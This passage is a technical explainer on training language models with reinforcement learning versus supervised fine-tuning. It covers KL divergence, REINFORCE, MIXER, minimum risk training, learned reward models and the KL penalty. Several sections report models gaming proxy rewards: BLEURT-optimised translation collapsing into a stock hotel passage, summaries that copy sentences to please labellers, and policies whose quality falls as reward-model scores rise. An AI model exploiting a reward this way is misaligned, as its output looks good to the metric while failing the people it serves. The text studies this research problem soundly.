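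$$D(P\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

The SFT loss differs from this only by the entropy of the data, which training cannot change. The reverse order averages over the model's responses instead:

$$D(\pi\,\|\,P) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{P(y)}$$

With the KL divergence in the order that SFT uses, the penalty is huge when people write a response to which the model gives almost no probability. The penalty is mild when the model produces responses that people never would, because $P(y)$ is zero for those responses and their terms drop out of the sum. In the reverse order, the penalty is large for producing responses that people never write and small for leaving out some of the ones they do.

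If the model can match the data exactly, both divergences reach zero at the same point, so the order matters only when the fit is imperfect. For example, a model could not exactly match the earlier dataset of "New York" and "Los Angeles" in equal numbers if it had to choose the second word without regard to the first.

| What the limited model writes | $D(P\,\|\,\pi)$ | $D(\pi\,\|\,P)$ |
|---|---|---|
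| "New York", "Los Angeles", "New Angeles" and "Los York", 25% each | 0.69 | infinite |
| "New York" every time | infinite | 0.69 |

Maximum likelihood selects the model in the top row, which writes nonsense half of the time. The reverse order selects the model in the bottom row (or the equivalent model that always writes "Los Angeles"), which never writes nonsense but omits half of the valid answers. The reverse order is better when one good response is enough, as it often is for an assistant, and worse when variety matters.

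SFT minimises $D(P\,\|\,\pi)$ rather than $D(\pi\,\|\,P)$ for a practical reason: it requires only samples from $P$, which the demonstrations provide. Computing $D(\pi\,\|\,P)$ requires $P(y)$ for whatever the model writes, and nobody knows how likely a contractor would have been to write an arbitrary new sentence. Something else, such as a reward, has to score the model's text.

RLHF in fact minimises a divergence in the reverse order. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$, its objective can be rewritten in two lines:

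$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \beta D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) \;=\; -\beta\, D(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \text{constant}$$

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The target $\pi^*$ is the starting model with its probabilities reweighted towards high-reward responses. A weaker penalty makes this reweighting stronger.

### Ten demonstrations, one of them wrong

Suppose ten people write a response to the same prompt. Nine responses are sound, and one invents a fact. Let $q$ be the probability that the trained model invents the fact, and suppose it otherwise writes a sound response. Up to a constant, the log-likelihood of the ten demonstrations is

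$$9\log(1-q) + \log q$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $1/q = 9/(1-q)$, so the loss is lowest at $q = 0.1$, where the model invents the fact 10% of the time. A model that invented it only 1% of the time would be better, but its average SFT loss on this choice would be higher, at 0.47 compared with 0.33.

If a sound response gets a reward of 1 and an invented fact gets 0, the expected reward is $1-q$. This is highest at $q=0$, where the model never invents the fact. With a KL penalty, the optimum is the reweighted distribution above, which still gives the invention some probability. Starting from the 10% model with $\beta = 0.5$, the invention rate falls to about 1.5%.

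Someone who prefers SFT could reply that greedy decoding would fix this example, which is true only if the majority of demonstrators are right. Greedy decoding would then select their response every time, and the model would never write the invention. If six of the ten demonstrators shared a misconception, greedy decoding would repeat it every time, while training on a reward that penalises the misconception would remove it.

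The other reply is to delete the bad demonstration, after which the likelihood optimum is also $q=0$. This is a good remedy where it is practical, but it requires somebody to judge each complete response, and those judgements amount to a reward applied to a fixed dataset. The example therefore supports judging whole responses more strongly than it supports reinforcement learning.

It also assumes a reward that can tell an invented fact from a true one. The rewards available in 2015 could not.

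### Why nobody could simply differentiate the score

Researchers who wanted to train on whole outputs already had automatic scores for them. The usual score for translation is BLEU, the overlap score from the captioning experiment, which also penalises outputs that are too short. The usual score for summaries is ROUGE. One version, ROUGE-2, measures the share of word pairs in a reference summary that also appear in the output.

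Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which requires knowing how a tiny change in each parameter would change the loss. BLEU and ROUGE do not provide this, because they are computed from finished text. Suppose a small change in the parameters moves the probability of "Canberra" from 0.35 to 0.36 and that of "Sydney" from 0.55 to 0.54. Greedy decoding still produces "Sydney", so the score does not change. It stays the same until "Canberra" overtakes "Sydney", then jumps. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jump. Sampling has the same problem, because the sampled word is either "Sydney" or "Canberra", with no intermediate values that would allow differentiation.

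Reinforcement learning maximizes the expected reward, which has the advantage of changing smoothly. In this example, if the reward is 1 for the right city, the expected reward after "The capital is" rises from 0.35 to 0.36.

### The REINFORCE gradient beside the SFT gradient

Ronald Williams published the basic method, REINFORCE, in 1992. For one prompt, the expected reward is a sum over all possible responses:

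$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

The parameters affect the probabilities but not the reward of a given text, so the gradient is

$$\nabla J = \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

No computer can add up a term for every possible response. However, the derivative of a logarithm gives $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$, and substituting this turns the sum into an average over the model's own responses. Sampling can estimate that. Since the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens,

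$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\, r(x,y) \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \Big]$$

The corresponding gradient for SFT is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[ \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \Big]$$

SFT raises the probability of every token in a demonstration with weight 1. REINFORCE applies the same update to a response the model wrote, but uses the response's reward as the weight. Because the reward is only a multiplier, it doesn't need to be differentiable, so it can be BLEU, a human rating, or any other numerical score.

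With rewards between 0 and 1, the formula can only raise the probability of sampled text, and it does so more for higher rewards. In practice, developers subtract a baseline $b$, such as the average reward, from each reward so that the formula lowers the probability of responses that score below average. This makes the gradient estimates much less noisy. It doesn't change their expected value, because probabilities add up to 1 and the average of $\nabla\log\pi$ is therefore zero.

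The table below applies both formulas to the choice of city, assuming "Melbourne" has the remaining probability of 0.10. Each entry is the push on the model's raw score for one of the three words, before the model converts the scores to probabilities. The reward is 1 for "Canberra" and 0 for the others, and the baseline is 0.35.

| Word and its probability | SFT | REINFORCE if the model draws "Canberra" | ... "Sydney" | ... "Melbourne" | REINFORCE on average |
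|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra, 0.35 | +0.65 | +0.42 | +0.12 | +0.12 | +0.23 |
| Sydney, 0.55 | −0.55 | −0.36 | −0.16 | +0.19 | −0.19 |
| Melbourne, 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.07 | +0.04 | −0.32 | −0.04 |

On average, the REINFORCE gradient points in the same direction as the SFT gradient but is only 0.35 times as large, because the model gives the right answer with probability 0.35. The same scaling by probability applies whenever exactly one response earns a reward. The model can learn from a good response only by generating it, so the average update shrinks as good responses become rarer. This is why REINFORCE from scratch failed for Ranzato and colleagues, whose vocabulary allows about $10^{40}$ possible ten-word headlines.

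REINFORCE also gives the same weight to every token in a response. If the model writes "The capital is Sydney", the update lowers the probability of "The", "capital" and "is" along with "Sydney". Other samples raise the probability of the first three words again, but it takes many samples to work out which word was wrong. SFT on a demonstration provides a separate target at every position.

### MIXER

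Ranzato and colleagues designed MIXER to get round the weak signal at the start. The name stands for Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce, and the method goes as follows:

1. Train the model on the demonstrations with ordinary cross-entropy until it is reasonably good. One of their models was by then about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 words at each step, compared with about 10,000 for an untrained model.
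2. For each demonstration of $T$ words, keep using cross-entropy for the first $T-\Delta$ positions, where $\Delta$ is usually two or three. Let the model write the last $\Delta$ words itself, score the whole output, and train those last words with REINFORCE.
3. After some passes through the data, hand over another $\Delta$ words, so that cross-entropy covers only the first $T-2\Delta$.
4. Continue until REINFORCE trains the entire output.

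Early on, the model has to find only two or three good words after a correct beginning, a far smaller search than for a whole sentence. Each later stage starts from a model that can already finish sentences well. The gradual transition seems necessary, since combining the two losses without it also failed to train the model from a random start. The baseline is a small linear model that predicts the reward from the network's internal state.

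The scores below come from greedy decoding, measured with ROUGE-2 for summaries and BLEU for the other two tasks. The middle column is essentially scheduled sampling, which trains on the model's own words but keeps the word-by-word loss.

| Task | Cross-entropy | Scheduled sampling | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| German–English translation | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
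| Image captions | 27.8 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

MIXER scored best on all three tasks, but in translation scheduled sampling achieved about 80% of MIXER's improvement without any reward for the whole sentence. In headline writing, scheduled sampling lowered the scores, while MIXER raised them by more than three points. The headline results are the best evidence in this experiment that the mismatch between training and evaluation may matter separately from exposure bias.

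A second comparison on the headline task tests the point about objectives more directly. The team trained one model to maximise ROUGE-2 and another to maximise BLEU, then scored each model on both metrics.

| What training maximised | ROUGE-2 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 13.01 | 8.16 |
| ROUGE-2 | 16.22 | 5.80 |
| BLEU | 15.1 | 9.32 |

Each metric improved most when the team trained on it directly. Both reinforcement-trained models were trained on their own outputs, so the difference between them supports the claim that the objective matters. But the model trained on ROUGE-2 had a lower BLEU score than the model trained only on likelihood. ROUGE-2 rewards a headline for including word pairs from the reference and does not penalise extra words, while BLEU penalises words that the reference lacks. If two rough measures of the same quality can diverge this much after training, at least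 one of them is a poor proxy for what readers want.

### Minimum risk training

Translation researchers mostly preferred a relative of REINFORCE called minimum risk training. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, brought it over from older statistical translation systems. They define the risk as the expected loss of the model's outputs,

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \sum_{(x,\,y^*)} \; \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \Delta(y, y^*)$$

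where $y^*$ is the reference translation and $\Delta$ is a loss for the complete sentence, such as BLEU with a minus sign. Minimising the risk then means maximising the expected BLEU score, which is the same goal as REINFORCE.

In their illustration, a sentence has only three possible translations, with losses of −1.0, −0.3 and −0.5. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 makes the worst translation the most likely and has a risk, or expected loss, of −0.50. Shifting the probabilities to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 lowers the risk to −0.83. Unlike the SFT loss, the risk changes when probability moves from a bad translation to a mediocre one.

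Real sentences have far too many translations to list, so the method draws a sample $S$ for each source sentence and renormalises the model's probabilities within it:

$$Q(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y' \in S} \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)^{\alpha}}$$

Training then minimises the average loss under $Q$. The exponent $\alpha$ controls how much the model's probabilities affect the weighting. Shen and colleagues used 0.005, which almost removes their effect: a translation a million times more probable than another gets only about 7% more weight. They drew 100 candidates per sentence and added the reference translation. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, later used only four candidates and no reference. Comparing several candidates for the same sentence serves as a baseline, since a candidate gains probability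 only at the expense of the others.

Minimum risk training improved Chinese–English translation by up to 7.2 BLEU points over likelihood training, and English–French and English–German by about 1.5 points each. Two people compared translations of 100 Chinese sentences without knowing which system had produced them. They preferred minimum risk training in about 54% of cases and likelihood training in about 23%. The sample is small, but it shows that training on BLEU could produce an improvement that people noticed.

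### Higher scores without better translations

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* reports a similar test on a much stronger model, with a different result. The model was trained on likelihood until it stopped improving, then refined on a mixture of likelihood and a sentence-level variant of BLEU. For English–French, refinement raised the BLEU score of an eight-model ensemble from 40.35 to 41.16, a record at the time. But human raters, scoring translations from 0 to 6, gave an average of 4.46 before refinement and 4.44 after it. Human translations scored 4.82, so there was still room for improvement.

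The Google team offered three possible explanations: the raters saw only 500 sentences, the BLEU gain may have been too small for people to notice, or BLEU may not measure what people mean by quality. The Chinese–English experiment gives some support to the second explanation, because just two judges could see a gain of several points there. Google left reinforcement learning out of its experiments on production data because it was unclear whether the method improved the translations or only the metric.

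Adjusting the beam search also produced part of the BLEU gain without training on the reward. On development data, the likelihood-trained model scored 30.3 with plain beam search and the refined model 32.0. When the search was adjusted to stop favouring translations that were too short or skipped parts of the source, the scores rose to 31.4 and 32.2, which narrowed the gap from 1.7 points to 0.8. The refined model had apparently learned from the reward, in part, to avoid leaving things out.

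Later work on translation also found small gains over strong systems. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2018) reported that training was unstable, but that careful tuning produced a new record for Chinese–English translation. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) concluded that it was hard to improve newer architectures with reinforcement learning when they were also trained on extra machine-translated data.

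In one summarisation study, the model with the highest ROUGE scores wrote summaries that people found hard to read. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) compared three ways of training a model to summarise news articles in a few sentences: likelihood alone, reinforcement learning on ROUGE alone, and a mixture of the two losses. ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that the output shares with the reference, was 35.49 for likelihood, 39.08 for reinforcement learning and 36.90 for the mixture. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) reports that the summaries from reinforcement learning alone were consistently rated low for both readability and relevance, and suggests that the model had lost some of the fluency it had learned from likelihood. Paulus and colleagues recommended the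 mixture, which keeps likelihood in the objective because it makes the output read like natural language, a quality that ROUGE cannot measure.

### Does the reward do the work?

The reward may not have caused even the gains in BLEU. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) trained a German–English system with REINFORCE and a BLEU reward, and its score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output, the score rose to 30.72.

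Their explanation is an effect they call peakiness. With a constant positive reward, every update raises the probability of whatever the model has just sampled. Over infinitely many samples these increases would cancel out. In practice the model samples only a few words in any given context, and nearly all of them were already likely. Likely words therefore gain probability at the expense of unlikely ones, and the distribution becomes more sharply peaked. Lowering the temperature has much the same effect and can also improve BLEU.

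Choshen and colleagues also doubted that REINFORCE could make good words probable if the model initially ranked them low. They simulated choosing one word from a vocabulary of about 30,000, with the highest reward for one correct word and a smaller reward for the ten words that the model initially preferred. In 100,000 updates, REINFORCE made the correct word the most probable only if it had started in second place. If it had started below fourth place, its probability hardly changed even after a million updates. This is a more extreme form of the weak signal in the Canberra table. In their real translation system, when the correct word was not already ranked first, it was outside the top three about half the time.

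They also proved that minimum risk training, in its usual sampled form, does not maximise the expected reward, because renormalising within the sample changes the objective. In their counterexample, a model with one parameter $\theta$ has the highest expected reward at $\theta = 0.25$, but the method settles at about 0.295. This lowers the expected reward only slightly, from 0.5625 to about 0.561, but it shows that nothing guarantees the method's good results.

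If the constant-reward result held generally, it would be a serious problem for RLHF, because a model could not learn human preferences that differed from its existing behavior. Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) tested whether it holds generally in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. They started with two models, one already trained on the translated talks used for reinforcement learning and the other trained on different texts, so that it had to adapt to the talks. The BLEU scores below are for beam search with five candidates.

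| Training after the starting model | Already trained on talks | New to talks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| REINFORCE, BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| The same with an average-reward baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on talks | – | 29.38 |

Their constant reward brought no improvement in either case, even though it sharpened the second model's distribution more than any informative reward did. So peakiness cannot explain the gains in the right-hand column. They also found that a baseline or a higher sampling temperature helped lift correct words out of the lowest ranks. Choshen and colleagues had studied a model with little left to learn from its reward, so all the effects were small and an artefact could easily account for them.

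The bottom row of the table shows that ordinary SFT on reference translations beat every form of reinforcement learning in the experiment. Kiegeland and Kreutzer wanted to know how much a model could learn from scores alone, as it would have to if people could rate translations but nobody had written better ones. They were not trying to beat SFT. Still, the result shows that SFT can do better despite its mismatched objective when the demonstrations are good and the alternative is learning from a noisy score.

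### The reward had to improve

By 2019, researchers could train a model to raise almost any score, and the main weakness had become the scores themselves. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) compared automatic metrics with existing human quality ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles. They checked whether each metric ranked an article's summaries in the same order as the raters did. The correlations for a dozen metrics, including several versions of BLEU and ROUGE, were between about 0.26 and 0.33, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Only about 41% of the summaries that ROUGE-2 identified as good were good according to the raters.

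ROUGE had become popular as a way to compare whole summarisation systems. Averaged over many articles, it ranks them fairly reliably because the errors on individual summaries cancel out. Reinforcement learning benefits little from this averaging because each update depends on the score of a particular response, so a metric that ranks systems adequately can still push training in the wrong direction.

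Böhm and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to predict the human ratings from the article and the candidate summary, without a reference summary, and used its predictions as the reward. People rated the resulting summaries higher than those from models trained on ROUGE or on likelihood. Stiennon and colleagues later compared a learned reward with ROUGE and found that, as optimisation increased, quality peaked sooner and at a lower level with ROUGE.

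A learned reward can also fail, sometimes more severely than a word count. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) used minimum risk training to optimise a translation model for BLEURT, a neural metric that agrees with human judgements of translations better than BLEU does. On English–German, the BLEURT score rose by 15% while BLEU fell to zero. The model had learned to produce a clumsy German passage about a well-situated hotel with helpful staff, which BLEURT scored highly against any reference, even "123". Two nearly identical versions of that passage made up more than a third of the model's output on the test set. When trained with BARTScore, another neural metric, the model translated many German sentences as "Mallorca!" repeated over and over.

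Training on another learned metric, COMET, stayed stable in all six translation directions, although BLEU scores fell somewhat. The hotel passage resembled reviews that were common in the translation data, so the model could easily happen to generate it, and BLEURT had no word-level check that would have exposed it. Yan and colleagues made training more robust by combining metrics and adding the likelihood loss back in. As in the summarisation work, the likelihood loss helped keep the model close to ordinary language, while the reward determined which ordinary sentences it should prefer.

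## The case for rewards learned from human judgements

BLEU and ROUGE can score a response only if somebody has written a reference for the same prompt. A reward model trained on human judgements needs no reference, so it can score whatever the policy writes, including a response that begins "The capital is Sydney".

A learned reward is meant to address both problems with stopping at SFT, because the policy trains on its own prefixes and the score covers the whole response. People have to judge only a small share of the responses. Stiennon and colleagues collected about 65,000 comparisons and trained a policy on a million of its own summaries, scored by the reward model.

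### Turning comparisons into a score

Developers usually ask people which response is better, not for marks out of ten. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) report that people found it hard to give consistent absolute scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful for training.

To build the reward model, a developer typically takes the SFT model and replaces its last layer, which outputs probabilities for the next token, with one that outputs a single number $r(x,y)$. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952. If $y_w$ is the response that a person preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected, it sets the probability of that choice to

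$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

This is also maximum likelihood training, applied to people's choices instead of the text they write. Suppose the reward model scores "The capital is Sydney." at 1.5 and "The capital is Canberra." at 0.5, and a labeller picks Canberra. The model assigned that choice a probability of 0.27, so the loss is 1.31, and the update raises Canberra's score and lowers Sydney's. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so developers have to set the zero point themselves. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the reference summaries averaged 0.

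Ouyang and colleagues collected more comparisons from each reading by asking their contractors to rank four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, because each response appeared in as many as eight separate updates. Keeping all the pairs for a prompt in the same update prevented this overfitting.

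The resulting scores are only moderately accurate, partly because people disagree. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. Reward models predicted the choices of the contractors whose judgements they were trained on 72% of the time, and the choices of other contractors 70% of the time.

### The penalty and the policy it leads to

With the KL penalty included, the policy maximises the average of

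$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

The logarithm, averaged over the policy's own responses, is the KL divergence from the policy to the starting model, $\pi_0$. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response and keeps its responses similar to those the reward model was trained on. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments on writing style, the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic, because the labellers judged only the style.

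The best possible policy for this objective is the reweighted starting model described earlier, and the derivation is short. For a given prompt, the probabilities of all responses must add up to 1. If a little extra probability were worth more on one response than on another, moving some across would improve the objective. At the optimum it must therefore be worth the same everywhere. The derivative of the objective with respect to $\pi(y)$ is $r(y) - \beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y)) - \beta$, and setting it equal to a constant gives

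$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Because this form is known, a developer can also fit it to the comparisons without sampling from the policy during training, which is the method of *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023).

In the earlier example with ten demonstrations, a sound response earned a reward of 1 and a response with an invented fact earned 0. Setting $\beta$ to 0.5 multiplies the weight of sound responses by $e^2$, which raises their probability from 0.90 to about 0.985. The table also includes other values of $\beta$, and its last column shows the results for a reward model that swaps the two rewards.

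| $\beta$ | Sound responses, correct reward model | Sound responses, reversed reward model |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.961 | 0.768 |
| 0.5 | 0.985 | 0.549 |
| 0.25 | 0.998 | 0.141 |
| 0.1 | above 0.9999 | 0.0004 |

Weakening the penalty increases both the benefit of a good reward model and the damage from a bad one. Stiennon and colleagues used $\beta = 0.05$. At that setting, if one response's reward is higher than another's by 1, the optimal policy multiplies its odds over the other by $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million, although a lead of 1 means only that 73% of people would prefer it. Training usually stops well short of this optimum. In a test with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues still found a considerable gap after two million sampled continuations. But policies still change substantially. The larger of Stiennon and colleagues' final policies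 had a KL divergence of 14 nats from its SFT model (a nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural), so a typical summary from it was about a million times more probable under the new policy than under the old one.

### From simulated robots to summaries

The method was first used on tasks that people could not easily demonstrate. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) gives the example of a simulated body with many joints and a shape unlike a person's. People find it hard to control such a body, or even to tell whether a single movement is good, but they can say which of two stretches of behaviour looks better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained reward models on such comparisons and used them to teach Atari games and simulated robot movement. People gave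 feedback on less than 1% of what the learner did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach some new behaviours.

Comparisons help little when all the behaviours being compared are equally bad, which is common at the start of training. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) therefore combined comparisons with demonstrations. The learner first imitated human players, then improved on that imitation with the help of a learned reward. RLHF for language models follows the same order.

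Ziegler and colleagues extended the method to pretrained language models, aiming at tasks for which demonstrations were missing or insufficient and automatic scores were poor substitutes for the real goal. They trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue passages from novels in a positive tone, using only 5,000 human comparisons. Labellers preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time. They preferred them 77% of the time to those of a model trained on an automatic sentiment classifier's score, so the learned reward worked better than the ready-made one.

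Their summarisation experiments, with 60,000 labels, went less well. Labellers preferred the model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, which the team considered worrying. The model had mostly learned to copy, which was not what the researchers had wanted. It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Copying did keep the summaries truthful. The team judged 26 of 30 Reddit summaries accurate, against 8 of 30 from an SFT baseline that paraphrased and often mixed up names. But labellers slightly preferred the first three sentences of the post. They had been told to penalise inaccuracy but given no instructions about copying, and looking for copied sentences is a quick way to check a summary.

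### Better than the summaries it learned from

Stiennon and colleagues, many of them from the same OpenAI team, tried again in 2020 with more careful data collection. They trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. On a set of comparisons, the labellers then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The texts were 123,169 Reddit posts, each with a summary of 24 to 48 tokens written by the person who posted it.

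The team fine-tuned GPT-3-style models on these summaries, collected 64,832 comparisons and trained reward models on those comparisons. They then ran reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update changes the policy. Every model in the final evaluation used greedy decoding, so differences in decoding cannot explain the results.

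Labellers preferred summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter feedback model to those written by Reddit users 61% of the time. They preferred summaries from an SFT model ten times larger to the users' summaries 43% of the time. A model that perfectly reproduced the distribution of the users' summaries would win half of such comparisons. Greedy decoding can change that figure a little, but the SFT objective doesn't train a model to exceed 50%. The summaries are also very short, so errors have little room to accumulate. The result therefore supports the argument about objectives better than the one about exposure bias.

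Some of the gain came from length, because the feedback models wrote longer summaries within the 48-token limit, and longer summaries cover more of the post. To correct for this, the team fitted a statistical model that predicted each choice from the two systems being compared and the ratio of their summaries' lengths, then estimated the preference at equal length. At 6.7 billion parameters, length explained about a third of the gap between the feedback and SFT models. After the correction, raters still preferred the feedback model's summaries to the Reddit users' about 65% of the time. In a separate rating on a scale of 1 to 7, 45% of the 6.7B feedback model's summaries got the top score, compared with 20% of the SFT model's and 23% of the Reddit users'.

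### InstructGPT against its own baseline

Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to prompts that customers had sent to OpenAI's models, for tasks such as brainstorming, rewriting and chat. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's responses to those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model about 73% of the time. A second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences, so the model had not merely learned the tastes of the people who trained it.

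The baseline in this comparison was not weak. Ouyang and colleagues trained the SFT models for 16 passes over the demonstrations, although their loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise after the first pass. They continued because the extra passes raised both the reward model's scores and people's ratings, and they used the reward model to select the final version. This is direct evidence for the argument about likelihood, because even without reinforcement learning, a model became better at writing responses that people liked while becoming worse at predicting held-out demonstrations.

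Reinforcement learning also lowered scores on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation, and the team had to mix pretraining updates into the third step to recover most of the drop.

Neither experiment shows how much of the gain came from the reward, because the feedback models learned from human data that the SFT models never received. The InstructGPT rankings covered more than twice as many prompts as the demonstrations, and the summary comparisons took thousands of hours of labelling. Stiennon and colleagues say that a fair test would have had labellers spend a similar amount of time writing high-quality demonstrations, which they could not afford. Their SFT model also learned from summaries written by Reddit users, while the reward model learned from the judgements of trained labellers who followed written criteria and also judged the final summaries. This second problem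 affects InstructGPT less, since its contractors wrote many of the demonstrations too.

Both experiments also switched to using the model's own outputs and scoring whole responses at the same time. They still show that training on human comparisons can lead a model to write responses that the people judging prefer to the text it first imitated.

### Demonstrations of knowledge the model lacks

In 2023 a new argument for reinforcement learning became popular, and it had to do with truthfulness. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the researchers behind InstructGPT, made it in a talk. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, wrote it out in more detail, having wondered for some time why imitating good answers should not be enough. It goes like this:

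1. A contractor writes the correct answer to a factual question, and the developer trains the model to reproduce it.
2. If the model already has the information from pretraining, it learns to retrieve it, which is what the developer wants.
3. If it does not, training raises the probability of the answer anyway. The model may just memorise this answer. If it generalises instead, it learns to give confident answers to questions of this kind with nothing to support them.
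4. The developer does not know which facts the model has, so some demonstrations will be of the harmful sort.

Suppose a contractor writing a training answer is asked who was mayor of a small town in 1931, and looks up the name. A model that has never seen the town's records learns to answer such questions with a plausible name. *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* makes the same point about uncertainty in general. A demonstrator who knows more than the model rarely needs to ask for clarification, so a model that copies this habit will ask too seldom. If the demonstrator knows less than the model, the model will ask too often.

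Under a reward, the model writes its own answer, and unsupported guesses are usually wrong and score badly. Whether it learns to say "I don't know" depends on the scores. Give 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-c$ for a wrong answer. A guess with probability $p$ of being right then pays more than abstaining when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With $c = 3$, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right, while with $c = 0$ it should always guess. The talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate* criticises existing training and tests for encouraging guessing by treating "I don't know" as no better than an error, and it proposes a scale like the one above. A reward learned from people also encourages guessing if the labellers cannot tell a wrong name from a right one.

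Goldberg's conclusion that developers "must use RL" for questions of this kind is too strong. A developer can ask the model the same question many times and, if it usually answers wrongly, write "I don't know" as the demonstration. This is still supervised training, although it requires checking the model's own answers. Goldberg also concedes that a model that never says "I don't know" cannot be rewarded for it, so some demonstrations of abstaining may have to come first.

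Evidence from InstructGPT also counts against the argument. A commenter on Goldberg's post pointed out that the study's SFT models made up facts less often than the models trained with reinforcement learning. Another replied that this was true only at the largest size and by a small margin. Even by that account, reinforcement learning did not reduce fabrication in the largest, most capable models.

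Goldberg's second argument is that demonstrations carry no negative signal. Suppose the demonstrations cover France, Japan and Britain, whose capitals are also their largest cities. They fit the rules "name the capital" and "name the largest city" equally well. Unless someone adds a country like Australia, whose capital is Canberra, the learner can't tell which rule is right. A learner that proposes "Sydney" for Australia and is told that this is wrong can rule out the largest-city rule. SFT lowers the probability of every alternative to the demonstrated token, whether the alternative is good or bad. Goldberg counts any method that uses an external score as reinforcement learning, so this argument supports scoring the model's attempts but doesn't favor a particular algorithm for using the scores.

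Judging can also be easier than writing. Most people can tell a good summary of a long report from a poor one faster than they can write a good one. Stiennon and colleagues expected learned rewards to matter most for tasks where a good demonstration takes great skill or a lot of time.

### Too much optimisation

The main objection to learning rewards from human judgements is that the reward model is itself only a proxy. In *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Schulman (2023) described RLHF as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between what developers want and what they get. Labellers' choices stand in for what users want, the reward model stands in for the labellers, and the policy is trained to score well on the reward model.

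Stiennon and colleagues measured the last part of this chain. They trained a series of policies against an earlier version of their reward model, with weaker and weaker KL penalties, and asked labellers to compare the policies' summaries with the reference summaries. The summaries improved at first but got worse with more optimisation, even though the reward model predicted further improvement. Eventually, its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. The most extreme policy had a KL divergence of 250 nats from its starting point.

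Human labels are too expensive for mapping such curves in detail. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the team used them to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score closely followed

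$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

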